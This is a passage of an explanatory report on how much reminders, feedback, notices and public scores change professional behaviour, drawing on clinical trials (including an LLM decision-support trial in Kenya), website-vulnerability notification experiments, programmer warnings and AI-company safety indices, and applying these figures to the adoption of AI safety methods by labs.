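| Audit and feedback (2012 edition) | 6 | Median −0.4 points (IQR −1.3 to 1.6) | Low |
| Manual paper reminders | 10 | Uncertain | Very low |
| Computer-generated paper reminders | 6 | Uncertain | Very low |
| Opinion leaders | 3 | Uncertain | Very low |

The feedback figure comes from the 2012 edition of *Audit and feedback* and covers yes-or-no outcomes. In five studies that measured outcomes on a continuous scale, the median improvement was 17% (interquartile range 1.5% to 17%). The median equals the upper quartile, probably because the reviewers weighted results by the number of clinicians and one large study had most of the weight. The current edition covers only professional practice.

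Flodgren and colleagues found three studies of opinion leaders that measured patient outcomes (bleeding after birth, the return of cancer, permanent colostomies and breastfeeding). One found a benefit and the other two found little or none. All three tested an opinion leader alongside other interventions, so they can't show how much the leader contributed.

A "very low" rating is not evidence that patients don't benefit. *Promoting professional behaviour change in healthcare*, a 2015 overview of reviews, reports that reminders improved care in 14 of 18 reviews, but improved patients' health in only 4 of the 11 that looked at it. Trials too small to detect a health benefit would produce this pattern even if there was one.

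Harms are just as uncertain. None of the studies in Cochrane's review of manual reminders reported on them, nor did any in the review by Arditi and colleagues, according to Cochrane's summary, *The effect of automatically generated reminders delivered to providers on paper*. The delayed treatments in the hard-stop trial were found because someone was monitoring for them.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

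*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports one recent trial that made patients' health its main outcome. The trial tested a tool called AI Consult in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private network. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult, treat most of the patients.

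AI Consult sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, a large language model made by OpenAI. The model compares the notes with Kenyan guidelines and responds with a colour: green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. Officers do not have to ask for the advice and can disregard it.

The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in the main analysis. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had "treatment failure", such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, having a missed diagnosis or dying.

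Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% CI 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool but is not statistically significant.

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), an appropriate treatment plan (1.71) and comprehensive notes (1.68). NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre involved in the trial, describes these results as better clinical decision-making.

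The results on specific measures of care are less encouraging. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure, start treatment for it or recognise malnutrition in children. These comparisons cover only some conditions, and several involve few patients. But the tool points out gaps in officers' notes, so it could improve their notes more than the care they give.

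Officers often did not fully follow the advice, even when the alert was red. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them.

| Response to a red alert | Share of 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

The panel judged that 716 of the officers' 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Officers fully complied in only 195 cases, so at least 521 of the other 805 decisions were unjustified. Alert fatigue caused by bad advice therefore cannot fully explain why officers did not fully comply. Some advice may have been impractical with a patient waiting, and officers who had already explained a treatment may have been reluctant to change it.

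### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio point in different directions

More patients had treatment failures with the tool than without it, but the adjusted odds ratio suggests that the tool reduced failures. Both can be true if officers with the tool saw more of their patients in clinics where failure was common.

Two invented clinics show how this works:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
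|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clinic | 10 of 800 (1.25%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| High-risk clinic | 8 of 200 (4%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| Both clinics | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) |

The failure rate is lower with the tool in each clinic but higher overall, because 80% of the tool's patients attended the high-risk clinic. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis removes the distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic.

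The Kenyan trial had imbalances of this kind. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, the figures were 401 and 1,088. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman than at clinics like Pipeline, the raw comparison made the tool look less effective than it was. Differences between individual officers could have had a similar effect.

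The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and the researchers used this kind of model for their main analysis. But it depends on the model being right and is based on only 196 failures. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker support than it sounds because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 results are not independent.

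An odds ratio of 0.77 would lower a failure rate of 2.0% to about 1.5%, or roughly 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's own range is from 13 fewer to 1 more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic because many patients fail to recover for reasons that advice to clinicians cannot change.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR story, reports the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The adjusted odds of failure fell by 23%, but the raw number of failures rose. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, says in the story that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Confirming a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% should take only about 40,000, using the researchers' assumed design effect of 1.5.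 The larger number may refer to hospital admissions and deaths, which are much rarer and which simulations suggested would require more than 100,000 patients.

Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, the boy might well have recovered from his cold within 14 days and been counted as a success.

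### The earlier study that counted errors

A study of almost the same tool in the same network had looked more encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits, and independent physicians checked the notes for errors. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

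| Kind of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Reduction in points | Implied rate without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 11.3 | 8.8 | 28% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 | 3.6 | 36% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 5.5 | 35% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 7.2 | 55% |

By these ratings, more than half of visits without the tool involved a treatment error. Yet when staff phoned patients afterwards, only 4.3% of the group without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of the group with it, and the difference was not significant. Most of the errors evidently did not affect whether they soon felt better, perhaps because many patients had infections that clear up anyway. Avoiding 7 treatment errors per 100 visits could therefore do very little for patients in the short term, although some of those errors might matter later.

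Judging visits from their notes may also exaggerate the improvement. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, grade the visits, its grades showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' grades. A language model may rate notes higher when another language model has helped to correct them. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, both of which had an interest in a good result. In the 2026 trial, OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

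Both studies found better notes but no clear benefit to patients. A benefit was also hard to show at Penda because it already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback. Korom and colleagues report that guideline adherence there had risen from 40% to over 90% within a year of an earlier set of on-screen reminders and other improvements, but there was no control group.

### What the strategies cost

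Health services can learn little from the Cochrane reviews about whether a strategy is worth its cost. Flodgren and colleagues found no study that reported the cost of using opinion leaders. Some studies of manual reminders reported the cost of each additional point of adherence, but they used so many different currencies and years that the reviewers were unsure what the figures meant.

In the Kenyan trial, using the language model cost 4 US cents per patient. If it really prevented 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, preventing each one would have cost about $8. Antibiotic spending was 15 cents per patient lower with the tool (95% CI 4 to 25 cents), which is more than the model cost. However, the researchers chose this comparison after the trial and looked at several types of drug, so the saving may be due to chance. The 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the tool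 and persuading officers to use it.

A full analysis has to count both the strategy and the care that it adds. A successful visit about an underused drug costs money twice, once for the visitor's time and again for the drug. Mason, Freemantle and colleagues, in *When Is It Cost-effective to Change the Behavior of Health Professionals?*, set out a method for this in 2001:

cost per unit of health = (cost of strategy ÷ extra patients treated + cost of treatment per patient) ÷ health gain per patient

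In an English trial, pharmacists' visits to general practices raised adherence by 5.2 percentage points, close to the Cochrane median for outreach, and cost $608 per practice for each guideline.

One guideline recommended ACE inhibitors, drugs that prolong life in people with heart failure. An average practice had about 55 such patients, so a 5.2-point gain meant 2.8 more patients treated. The visit therefore cost about $214 for each of them. Treatment cost another $1,035 and added 0.48 years of life on average:

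($214 + $1,035) ÷ 0.48 ≈ $2,600 per year of life

Without the visit, each year of life gained would cost $2,156. Paying for the visit raised that cost by about a fifth, but it was still very good value.

Another guideline advised doctors to choose older antidepressants over newer ones, which cost $75 more per patient and worked no better. A practice had about 142 patients to whom this applied, and the visit changed treatment for 7.4 of them. The health service would have spent $82 on the visit for each patient whose treatment changed, which is more than the $75 saved on drugs.

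Outreach visits had the same effect on adherence in both cases, but they were good value for ACE inhibitors and poor value for antidepressants, because the health gains from ACE inhibitors were worth much more than the savings from cheaper antidepressants. In practices with one or two doctors, visits raised adherence by 13.5 points, and the antidepressant visits saved $5 per patient. But that figure ranged from a saving of $30 to a loss of $82, so it is weak evidence for visiting small practices.

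These results depend on some generous assumptions. Mason and colleagues left out the cost of the doctors' time and of writing the guidelines, and they used the average effect across all the guidelines because the trial was too small to estimate each guideline's effect separately. They also assumed that the effect lasts a year. If it lasted only six months, the visit would cost twice as much per patient treated. The ACE inhibitor visits would still be worthwhile, at about $3,050 per year of life gained, but the loss on each antidepressant patient would grow from $7 to about $89.

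## Experiments and observations among software engineers and AI companies

Security researchers often find a fault shared by thousands of websites and notify the people who run them. These notices resemble audit and feedback because they report a measured shortcoming in the recipients' work. Tools that warn programmers of mistakes as they write or submit code are somewhat like reminders. Researchers have tested both kinds of message against control groups. AI companies receive public scores for transparency and safety, but there is no control group for judging the effect of these scores.

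In the website experiments, the equivalent of adherence is the share of operators who repair the fault. Every site has the fault at the start, so adherence begins at zero and could rise by 100 percentage points. Most clinical trials have less room for improvement because some patients already receive the recommended care.

### Notices to the operators of faulty systems

For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues wrote to thousands of network operators about three problems: industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach, gaps in firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to flood a victim with traffic. The most effective notice was a detailed email sent straight to the contact address in the public register of networks. Compared with a control group, about 11% more of the contacts fixed at least one machine within two weeks.

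Even with this notice, no more than 18% of contacts did anything, and fewer than 60% of those who acted secured all of their machines. The firewall result also lacks a true control group, because the researchers had to warn every operator before a related study came out. They used the 25 days before the notices as a substitute.

The notices had no significant effect on the servers that attackers could use for flooding. Attackers were already using these servers, and other groups had already warned the operators. Most operators who were willing to respond to a warning had probably done so before the experiment began.

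Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues studied 44,790 vulnerable websites in early 2016 for *Hey, You Have a Problem*. Most ran an outdated version of WordPress, a popular program for building websites, and their owners could fix the problem with a free update. The other 925 had a flaw in their own code that let attackers run commands in a visitor's browser. The researchers randomised the sites to five groups and sent notices to four of them through different channels and none to the fifth.

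In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) tested notices to website owners about a legal problem. German websites that use Google Analytics, a tool for counting visitors, must turn on a setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses before Google stores them. The researchers scanned 1.3 million sites and found that 12.7% were breaking this rule. They then randomised 4,594 site owners to a control group or to one of 18 versions of a notice.

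| Experiment | Repaired with notice | Repaired without notice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and colleagues, outdated WordPress | 25.8% | 23.3% | 2.5 points |
| Stock and colleagues, flaws in a site's own code | 12.6% | 2.2% | 10.4 points |
| Li and colleagues, most effective notice | up to 18% | – | about 11 points |
| Maass and colleagues, all notices | 56.6% | 9.2% | 47.4 points |

Stock and colleagues describe the WordPress result as an increase of 11.2%. This is relative to the control group's 23.3%, so the gain in percentage points is much smaller. The *Errata Slip* from USENIX, which published the study, revises the relative gains for the four channels to between 7.7% and 13.8%, with an average of 10.8%.

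Of the 8,773 WordPress sites in the control group, which received no notice, 1,134 moved to a safer version during the experiment, and another 360 stopped using WordPress or went offline. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited their notices with repairing a quarter of the sites.

Flaws in a site's own code had no ready-made update, and only 4 of the 185 control sites repaired theirs, so the notices could make more of a difference. Some of the 10-point gain was luck, because nine notified sites shared a flaw that no control site had, and all nine became safe on the same day. Without those nine repairs, the repair rate among notified sites falls from 12.6% to about 11%.

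Contamination probably hid part of the effect in the WordPress experiment. Stock and colleagues randomised websites rather than owners, and one administrator who was notified about a single site repaired several. Maass and colleagues avoided this problem by putting all of an owner's sites in the same group.

### What persuaded website owners

Maass and colleagues tested every combination of two media, three senders and three ways of describing the problem, so they could measure the effect of each separately. One version of the notice mentioned only visitors' privacy. A second added that the site was violating the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and a third also mentioned fines of up to 4% of annual turnover. The table shows how many owners had fixed the problem after about five weeks, before any reminder.

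| Feature of the notice | Version | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Email | 33.7% |
| | Letter | 44.4% |
| Sender | University computer scientists | 38.6% |
| | Private citizen | 40.1% |
| | University law group | 45.0% |
| Description | Privacy problem | 30.4% |
| | Violation of the GDPR | 43.4% |
| | Violation of the GDPR, with fines | 49.9% |
| No notice | – | 7% |

The description of the problem made the biggest difference, with a gap of almost 20 points between the mildest version and the one that mentioned fines. The sender mattered less. Computer scientists at a university did no better than an unknown private citizen, and only the gap between them and the law group was statistically significant.

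The least effective combination was an email from computer scientists about privacy, which is close to what security researchers usually send. After five weeks, 18% of its recipients had repaired the problem, 11 points more than in the control group. This gain is similar to those in the experiment by Li and colleagues and to those for flaws in a site's own code. With the most effective combination, a letter from the law group that mentioned fines, 61% of recipients had repaired the problem. Much of the unusually large average effect seems to come from the use of letters, the law group as sender and the mention of fines.

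The researchers could not fine anyone, but the legal risk they described was real. A German court had recently ruled against a website owner over this setting, and competitors could send owners a formal warning and a bill. Doctors who received letters about their antibiotic prescribing in England or Ontario faced no comparable penalty. Fixing the website was also much easier than changing a prescribing habit, because it only required changing one setting.

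Among the owners who fixed the problem, 36% went further than the notice asked and removed Google Analytics altogether, losing their visitor statistics. This may have been sensible for many of them, since about a fifth of the owners in a later survey had not known that their site used the tool.

A more recent German experiment found no such advantage for particular senders or descriptions. In *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026) notified the owners of 581 hacked websites. Attackers had altered the sites to redirect some search-engine visitors to a fake pharmacy or casino. The notices came from a university, a hosting company or the German government's computer emergency response team. Some described only the problem, while others warned that the site's reputation could suffer or that the hosting company might block it.

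After eight weeks and up to two emails, 42% of the notified sites were clean. Within the 56-day observation period, the average time to repair was 40 to 42 days for sites notified by each of the three senders and 52 days for the control group. Neither the sender nor the description made a significant difference.

There are two reasons to be careful with these results. The first is that the control group was not fully random. The hosting companies notified their own customers, and the researchers never left schools, hospitals or doctors without a notice. The second is that the experiment was too small to detect modest differences between messages. Each description went to about 193 owners, so a difference between two repair rates of around 42% would have a margin of error of about 10 points:

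1.96 × √(2 × 0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 193) = 0.098

Hennig and colleagues' experiment could easily have missed an advantage like the 6.5 points that Maass and colleagues found for mentioning fines rather than the law alone. Hennig and colleagues also left out legal threats, because German law gave only vague grounds for holding the owner of a hacked site liable. Their experiment therefore does not contradict the earlier finding about fines.

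A hosting company or internet provider can also cut off a vulnerable system until its owner repairs it. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, studied such quarantines because ordinary notices had produced disappointing results. Hennig and colleagues cite the work as evidence that quarantine raises repair rates. Like the hard stop for warfarin in Philadelphia, quarantine works by blocking something the recipient needs, so a mistaken block could do real harm.

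### Getting a notice read

Most of the notices that Stock and colleagues sent never reached anyone who could act on them. Of 35,832 reports about vulnerable sites, recipients opened only 2,064, or 5.8%. About 40% of the site owners who read a report then fixed the problem. Multiplying the two figures gives a result close to the 2.5-point gain for WordPress sites:

0.058 × 0.40 = 2.3%

The match is partly a coincidence, because some of those owners would have updated their sites anyway and others may have acted on the email without opening the report. It still suggests that getting the message to owners was harder than persuading them to act. For half of the WordPress sites contacted through standard addresses such as "webmaster" or "info", every email bounced.

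Maass and colleagues avoided most of this by collecting addresses by hand, and only 3.5% of their emails bounced. German law helped by requiring almost every website to publish contact details. At 75 seconds per site, visiting the initial sample of 7,979 sites took at least 166 hours. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still describes finding reliable contacts at scale as a challenge for security researchers, as the number of vulnerabilities and the number of people they affect have grown.

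Li and colleagues got a weaker response to their notices about firewalls when they asked an intermediary to pass them on than when they emailed operators directly. Two days after the notices, 9.8% of operators who received a detailed email had fixed something, compared with 3.1% when the researchers wrote to the emergency response team in the operator's country and 1.4% when they asked the American team to inform the others. One national team said the American team had never forwarded anything.

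Emails that reach the right inbox can also go unnoticed or be ignored. Only two of Hennig and colleagues' emails are known to have bounced, yet many owners who had not repaired their sites said they had never noticed the message. Of 42 who agreed to an interview, 28 had read it. Eleven of the 42 had read it but taken it for spam, and nine did not think the problem was important enough to deal with at once. One owner said the subject line, "Important information", made the email look like the many unimportant ones that arrive every day.

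A small average effect may mean that few people noticed the message rather than that it failed to persuade them, as with the Ontario antibiotic letters, which few doctors remembered receiving. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran a further experiment with more than 24,000 sites to find out why notices have so little effect. Hennig and colleagues report that letters, phone calls and social media worked somewhat better than email in that experiment but took more manual work.

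### Repeated notices and lasting repairs

Li and colleagues also tested whether a second notice helps. A month after the first, they wrote again to a randomly chosen half of the contacts who had received a detailed email and not fixed anything. The second notice made no visible difference for any of the three problems, but with between 92 and 202 contacts in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

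This was a randomised test of repetition, unlike the comparisons across trials of clinical feedback. But it repeated a message these operators had already ignored, whereas a doctor's second feedback report contains new figures and shows whether anything has changed since the first.

Maass and colleagues accidentally tested the effect of making a message more severe. They meant each reminder to describe the problem in the same way as the first notice, but by mistake every reminder letter from the law group mentioned fines. Among owners who received a reminder, 45% then repaired the problem if their first letter had also mentioned fines, compared with 32% if it had mentioned only the law and 30% if it had mentioned only privacy.

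This result is surprising, because the threat was new to the owners whose first letters were milder. The researchers suggest that some owners recognised the letterhead and did not read the second letter closely. If so, the most persuasive argument belongs in the first message. The evidence is weak, because nobody planned the comparison and no group received the milder letter twice.

Seven months after their study, Maass and colleagues found that about 95% of the 2,224 sites that had fixed the problem by its end were still in order. The written justifications in Daniella Meeker's antibiotic trial had a much less lasting effect. A website owner only has to change a setting once, whereas a doctor has to make the right decision for each patient.

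### Warnings while programmers write code

A programmer who makes a mistake with encryption may not notice, because the program still runs. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) tested a remedy much like an on-screen reminder. They changed a widely used encryption library (a collection of ready-made code) to display a warning when a programmer chose an insecure method. The warning identified the line of code, explained the risk and included a secure replacement to copy.

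The researchers randomised volunteers to the ordinary library or the altered one and asked them to do two short tasks, encrypting a text and storing a key safely. The analysis covers 53 experienced Python programmers. Those with the altered library saw a warning for 11 insecure solutions and made 8 of them secure (73%). Those with the ordinary library wrote 22 insecure solutions that would have triggered a warning and made one of them secure (5%).

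The difference of 68 points covers only cases in which someone had already made a mistake that the software could detect. It is not comparable with the average gain of 5.8 points from clinical decision support, which covers all patients for whom the care was recommended. Among all working solutions, 50.7% were secure with the altered library and 26.9% with the ordinary one, still a gain of 24 points even though the warning appeared in only half of the insecure cases.

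The programmers may also have been easier to persuade than most. The researchers sent 38,533 email invitations and offered no payment, so those who took part were probably unusually interested. The researchers also told them to imagine writing an app for people in dangerous places whose devices might be hacked. The dropout rate was 78% among those who started with the altered library and 55% among the others. The warnings do not seem to have driven people away, since only five of those who left had seen one, but uneven dropout can make two groups differ in other ways.

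Part of the benefit probably came from giving programmers new information rather than reminding them of what they knew. In the encryption task, everyone who saw a warning later judged correctly whether their code was secure, compared with 66% of programmers who made similar mistakes without a warning. McDonald's 1976 reminders, by contrast, seem to have helped mainly by drawing doctors' attention to things they already knew.

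Gorski and colleagues studied programmers' first encounter with the warnings, so participants had no time to grow tired of them, and they list habituation as a subject for later research. Of the three solutions that stayed insecure after a warning, one came from a programmer who tried to switch the warning off. Programmers who saw several warnings a day might try this more often, much as doctors learn to override alerts.

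### Comments during code review at Facebook

Facebook's experience suggests that the timing of a message can matter more than its content. The company uses programs that check code for likely mistakes without running it. In one case, engineers fixed 0% of the possible bugs when they received them in lists outside their normal work. They fixed 70% when the program instead commented on new code as an engineer submitted it for colleagues to review.

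Facebook gives a similar figure for Infer, one of these programs, which posts its comments during code review. Over several months, developers fixed around 80% of the issues it reported. The company emphasizes accurate reports so that Infer helps developers without slowing them down.

A comment during code review goes to the engineer who wrote the change, while they still remember the code and have to work on it anyway. A list of old bugs may reach someone who has never seen the code and has to put other work aside to understand it. Code that has run for months without obvious trouble can also seem safe enough to leave alone.

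The clinical reviews show a much smaller advantage for reminders over feedback, a few percentage points at most. This may be partly because Facebook's comparison came closer to changing only the timing. Both the lists and the comments named particular bugs that an engineer could still fix, whereas clinical feedback mostly concerns past decisions.

The 70-point gap comes from observation rather than a randomised trial. The bugs in new code may have been easier to fix than those on the lists. The fix rate also counts bugs that would have been fixed without the program, such as those a colleague would have noticed when reviewing the change. The comparison is good evidence that engineers can ignore a list entirely, but it is a less reliable guide to how many extra bugs the comments removed.

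During review, Facebook sends some security issues to the security engineer on duty, who can decide whether to raise them with the author. This spares most engineers warnings that they might not understand, but it takes up an expert's time.

### Documentation and shared code in machine learning

Researchers in machine learning have tried similar methods to improve how people document and share their work. In 2023, Avinash Bhat and colleagues described DocML, a tool that prompts developers to fill in a model card while they build a model. A model card is a short document about a model's purpose, limits and ethical risks. Bhat's team found that published cards often fell well short of the format's guidelines. The tool improved documentation in a laboratory study, but such a study cannot show whether developers would keep responding to the prompts for months while working to deadlines.

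NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, combined a checklist with a new policy in 2019. Authors had to answer questions about how others could reproduce their results, and the conference expected them to share their code but did not strictly require it. Joelle Pineau and colleagues reported in 2021 that about three quarters of accepted papers came with code in 2019, up from about half in 2018.

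That is a rise of about 25 points, far more than most clinical strategies achieve. However, every author faced the new rules at the same time, and code sharing was already becoming more common in the field. ICML, another large conference, had reached about two thirds earlier in 2019. The checklist and the code policy also arrived together, so their effects are impossible to separate. Authors also had a strong reason to cooperate, since they wanted the conference to accept their papers.

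### Public scores for AI companies

Two indices give AI companies roughly the kind of audit and feedback that doctors receive. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their large AI models, such as what data they used for training. In the AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, a panel of experts grades companies' safety practices. The results of both are public and compare each company with its competitors.

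The average transparency score rose by 21 points and then fell by almost as much:

| Edition of the transparency index | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 |

Neither change measures the effect of being scored. The researchers looked for public information themselves for the first edition, but for the second they asked companies to submit reports, which companies used to disclose information they had not published before. The set of companies changed each time, and the 2025 edition introduced new questions, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive.

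The new disclosures in 2024 are the best evidence that the index had some effect, because companies made them as part of the scoring process. They show that companies will answer some questions when a researcher asks, but not that any company changed how it builds or tests its models.

Grades in the AI Safety Index have mostly risen:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
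| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D |
| Alibaba | – | – | D− |

Five of the six companies that were in both the first and third editions improved. They may have been responding to the grades, but new laws, pressure from customers and more capable models also gave companies reasons to publish safety policies in 2025. The panel and the criteria also changed between editions. Zhipu's fall from D to F and return to D within a year may be due as much to the grading as to the company's practices.

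Regression to the mean is another possible cause, especially for companies with the lowest grades, since the panel may have overlooked a document or one expert may have been unusually strict. The indices have no control group of unscored companies, and a useful one would be hard to create with so few large AI developers.

A company can also raise its score without becoming safer. Publishing a policy may earn points whether or not staff follow it, just as a doctor can improve a feedback report by recording a different diagnosis. In the website experiments, researchers scanned each site to see whether the fault was still there, so they did not have to rely on the owners' accounts. Outsiders can similarly check whether a company has published a document, but they usually cannot see how its engineers test a model before release.

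## What the clinical effect sizes imply for getting AI labs to adopt safety methods

A safety method, such as a test for dangerous behaviour or a way of monitoring a model, does no good until the people who build AI systems use it. The clinical trials suggest an argument about how far promoting such a method will help:

1. Informing and prompting professionals usually raises adherence by only a few percentage points.
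2. People who promote safety methods to engineers and AI labs rely on similar means, such as papers, talks, advice and public scores.
3. So, without a specific reason to think otherwise, we should expect promotion to raise the use of a safety method by only a few points.

The worry behind this argument is familiar in AI safety, though people there usually don't cite clinical figures. *Reshaping the AI Industry* imagines a solution to the alignment problem (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) that needs 10% more computing power for training. The essay says companies might ignore it, or promise to use it once their models become dangerous and then misjudge when that happens.

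*London Alignment Workshop 2026*, a conference summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a similar complaint from Adam Gleave, who works there. He argued that usable safety tools already exist but the field largely fails to use them. But he blames the lack of a shared standard for what counts as safe, without which companies and governments cannot hold each other to account. If he is right, better publicity for the tools would achieve little.

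### Whether the clinical figures apply to engineers

The claim about professionals is well supported for doctors, where the median improvements in the latest Cochrane reviews range from 2.7 percentage points for feedback to 10.8 for opinion leaders. It is less well supported for other groups, since the effects of notices to website owners ranged from 2.5 to 47 points.

The means of changing practice in AI labs and in health services are only partly similar. Papers and talks resemble the printed materials and educational meetings that health services use, and public scores resemble feedback. But unlike a doctor changing a prescription, an engineer may need computing time and a manager's permission to run an extra safety test.

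*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies handle issues such as fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. More than 120 also found that staff often lacked the necessary expertise, even when this work was their job. Over 100 found that the available tools and guidelines were too general to apply to real projects. A course can teach engineers what a fairness measure means, but they also need time to calculate it before a launch.

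These studies can't provide an average effect to compare with the clinical one. Researchers interviewed staff in 106 of them and ran controlled experiments in only two. Most of the studies, like the surveys of doctors by Cabana and colleagues, show what people believe is stopping them. The tasks studied most often were fairness testing, documentation and explaining a model's output. These may be easier to adopt than a method that could delay a release.

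According to the review, practitioners had limited familiarity with free fairness-testing software before 2022, but in studies since 2023, many use it in their daily work and adapt it to their own products. New company policies and laws arrived in the same years, so we cannot tell what caused the change. Still, it shows that industry practice can shift considerably over several years, even if a single campaign would have moved it by only a few percentage points.

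### Many staff decisions or a few company decisions

Suppose that engineers make 10,000 decisions a year to which a safety method applies, such as whether to run a particular test after changing a model. If promotion has the average effect of clinical feedback, 6.2 percentage points, they will use the method 620 more times:

10,000 × 0.062 = 620

Now suppose that six companies each decide once whether to adopt the method, and that promotion raises each company's probability of adopting it by the same 6.2 points. The expected number of extra adopters is:

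6 × 0.062 = 0.37

No company can adopt 0.37 of the time, so the most likely result is that nothing changes. If the companies decide independently, and promotion never puts a company off, the chance that it changes no decision at all is 68%:

(1 − 0.062)⁶ = 0.68

If the companies copy each other, the chance of winning over none of them rises to about 94%, and the chance of winning over all six is 6%. The expected number won over is 0.37 whether or not they copy each other.

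A company's decision can also affect far more cases than an engineer's. Suppose engineers at one lab currently use the method in 40% of the 10,000 cases, and a company rule would raise this to 90%, adding 5,000 uses. Persuading the engineers adds 620 uses (10,000 × 0.062), while a 6.2-point increase in the chance of a rule adds only 310 on average (5,000 × 0.062). Persuading management is better if it raises the chance of a rule by more than 12.4 points (620 ÷ 5,000), which may be realistic where a few managers are already sympathetic. For some methods, such as postponing a release, persuading management is the only option because an engineer cannot do it on her own.

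The weak point in the company calculation is the 6.2 figure, which comes from doctors repeatedly making the same kind of decision. There is no particular reason to expect an organisation's one-off choice to shift by the same amount.

### How organisations respond to evidence

American cities provide some direct evidence on adoption by organisations. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with a nudge unit between 2015 and 2019. The trials tested changes to letters, emails and other messages to the public, such as a simpler letter about unpaid traffic fines. Conditions for adoption were unusually good because the changes were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and the cities had dealt with most legal and political objections before the trials began.

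The researchers then asked every department whether it had used a tested version after the trial ended. Departments had done so in 20 of the 73 cases.

| Trials | Share that led to adoption |
|---|---|
| All 73 | 27% |
| Result zero or negative | 25% |
| Result positive but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Result positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| Changed a message the city already sent (21 trials) | 67% |
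| Tested a new message (52 trials) | 12% |

Adoption depended on whether the city had already been sending the message, and the strength of the evidence made little difference overall. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. When a city mails a letter every year, someone is already responsible for it and can easily change the wording. A new letter needs a budget, a schedule and a person to send it, and most cities stopped sending new letters after the trial.

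Nobody assigned the two kinds of trial at random, so departments that already sent a message might have been better run. But the gap was just as large between trials in the same city. The gap was also nearly identical for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so postage does not explain it.

Evidence seemed to affect adoption once a routine existed. In trials of existing messages, cities adopted 90% of the changes that produced statistically significant improvements and 45% of the others, although there were only 21 such trials.

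The researchers also asked city staff what would help them adopt successful nudges. Staff rated having their leaders make it a priority highest, and reminders and stronger evidence lowest. These are only opinions, but they match what the cities did. They suggest that a better paper and a follow-up email may not be enough to change what a lab does.

The 27% doesn't measure the effect of persuasion, because every city received evidence. A Brazilian experiment in *How Research Affects Policy*, by Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, is more useful for estimating that effect. The researchers invited randomly selected mayors to a session about research on tax reminder letters, which are cheap and effective. Attending raised the probability that a municipality used the letters by 10 percentage points. Columbia Business School describes this as a 33% increase, measured 15 to 24 months later, which implies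 that about 30% would have used them anyway.

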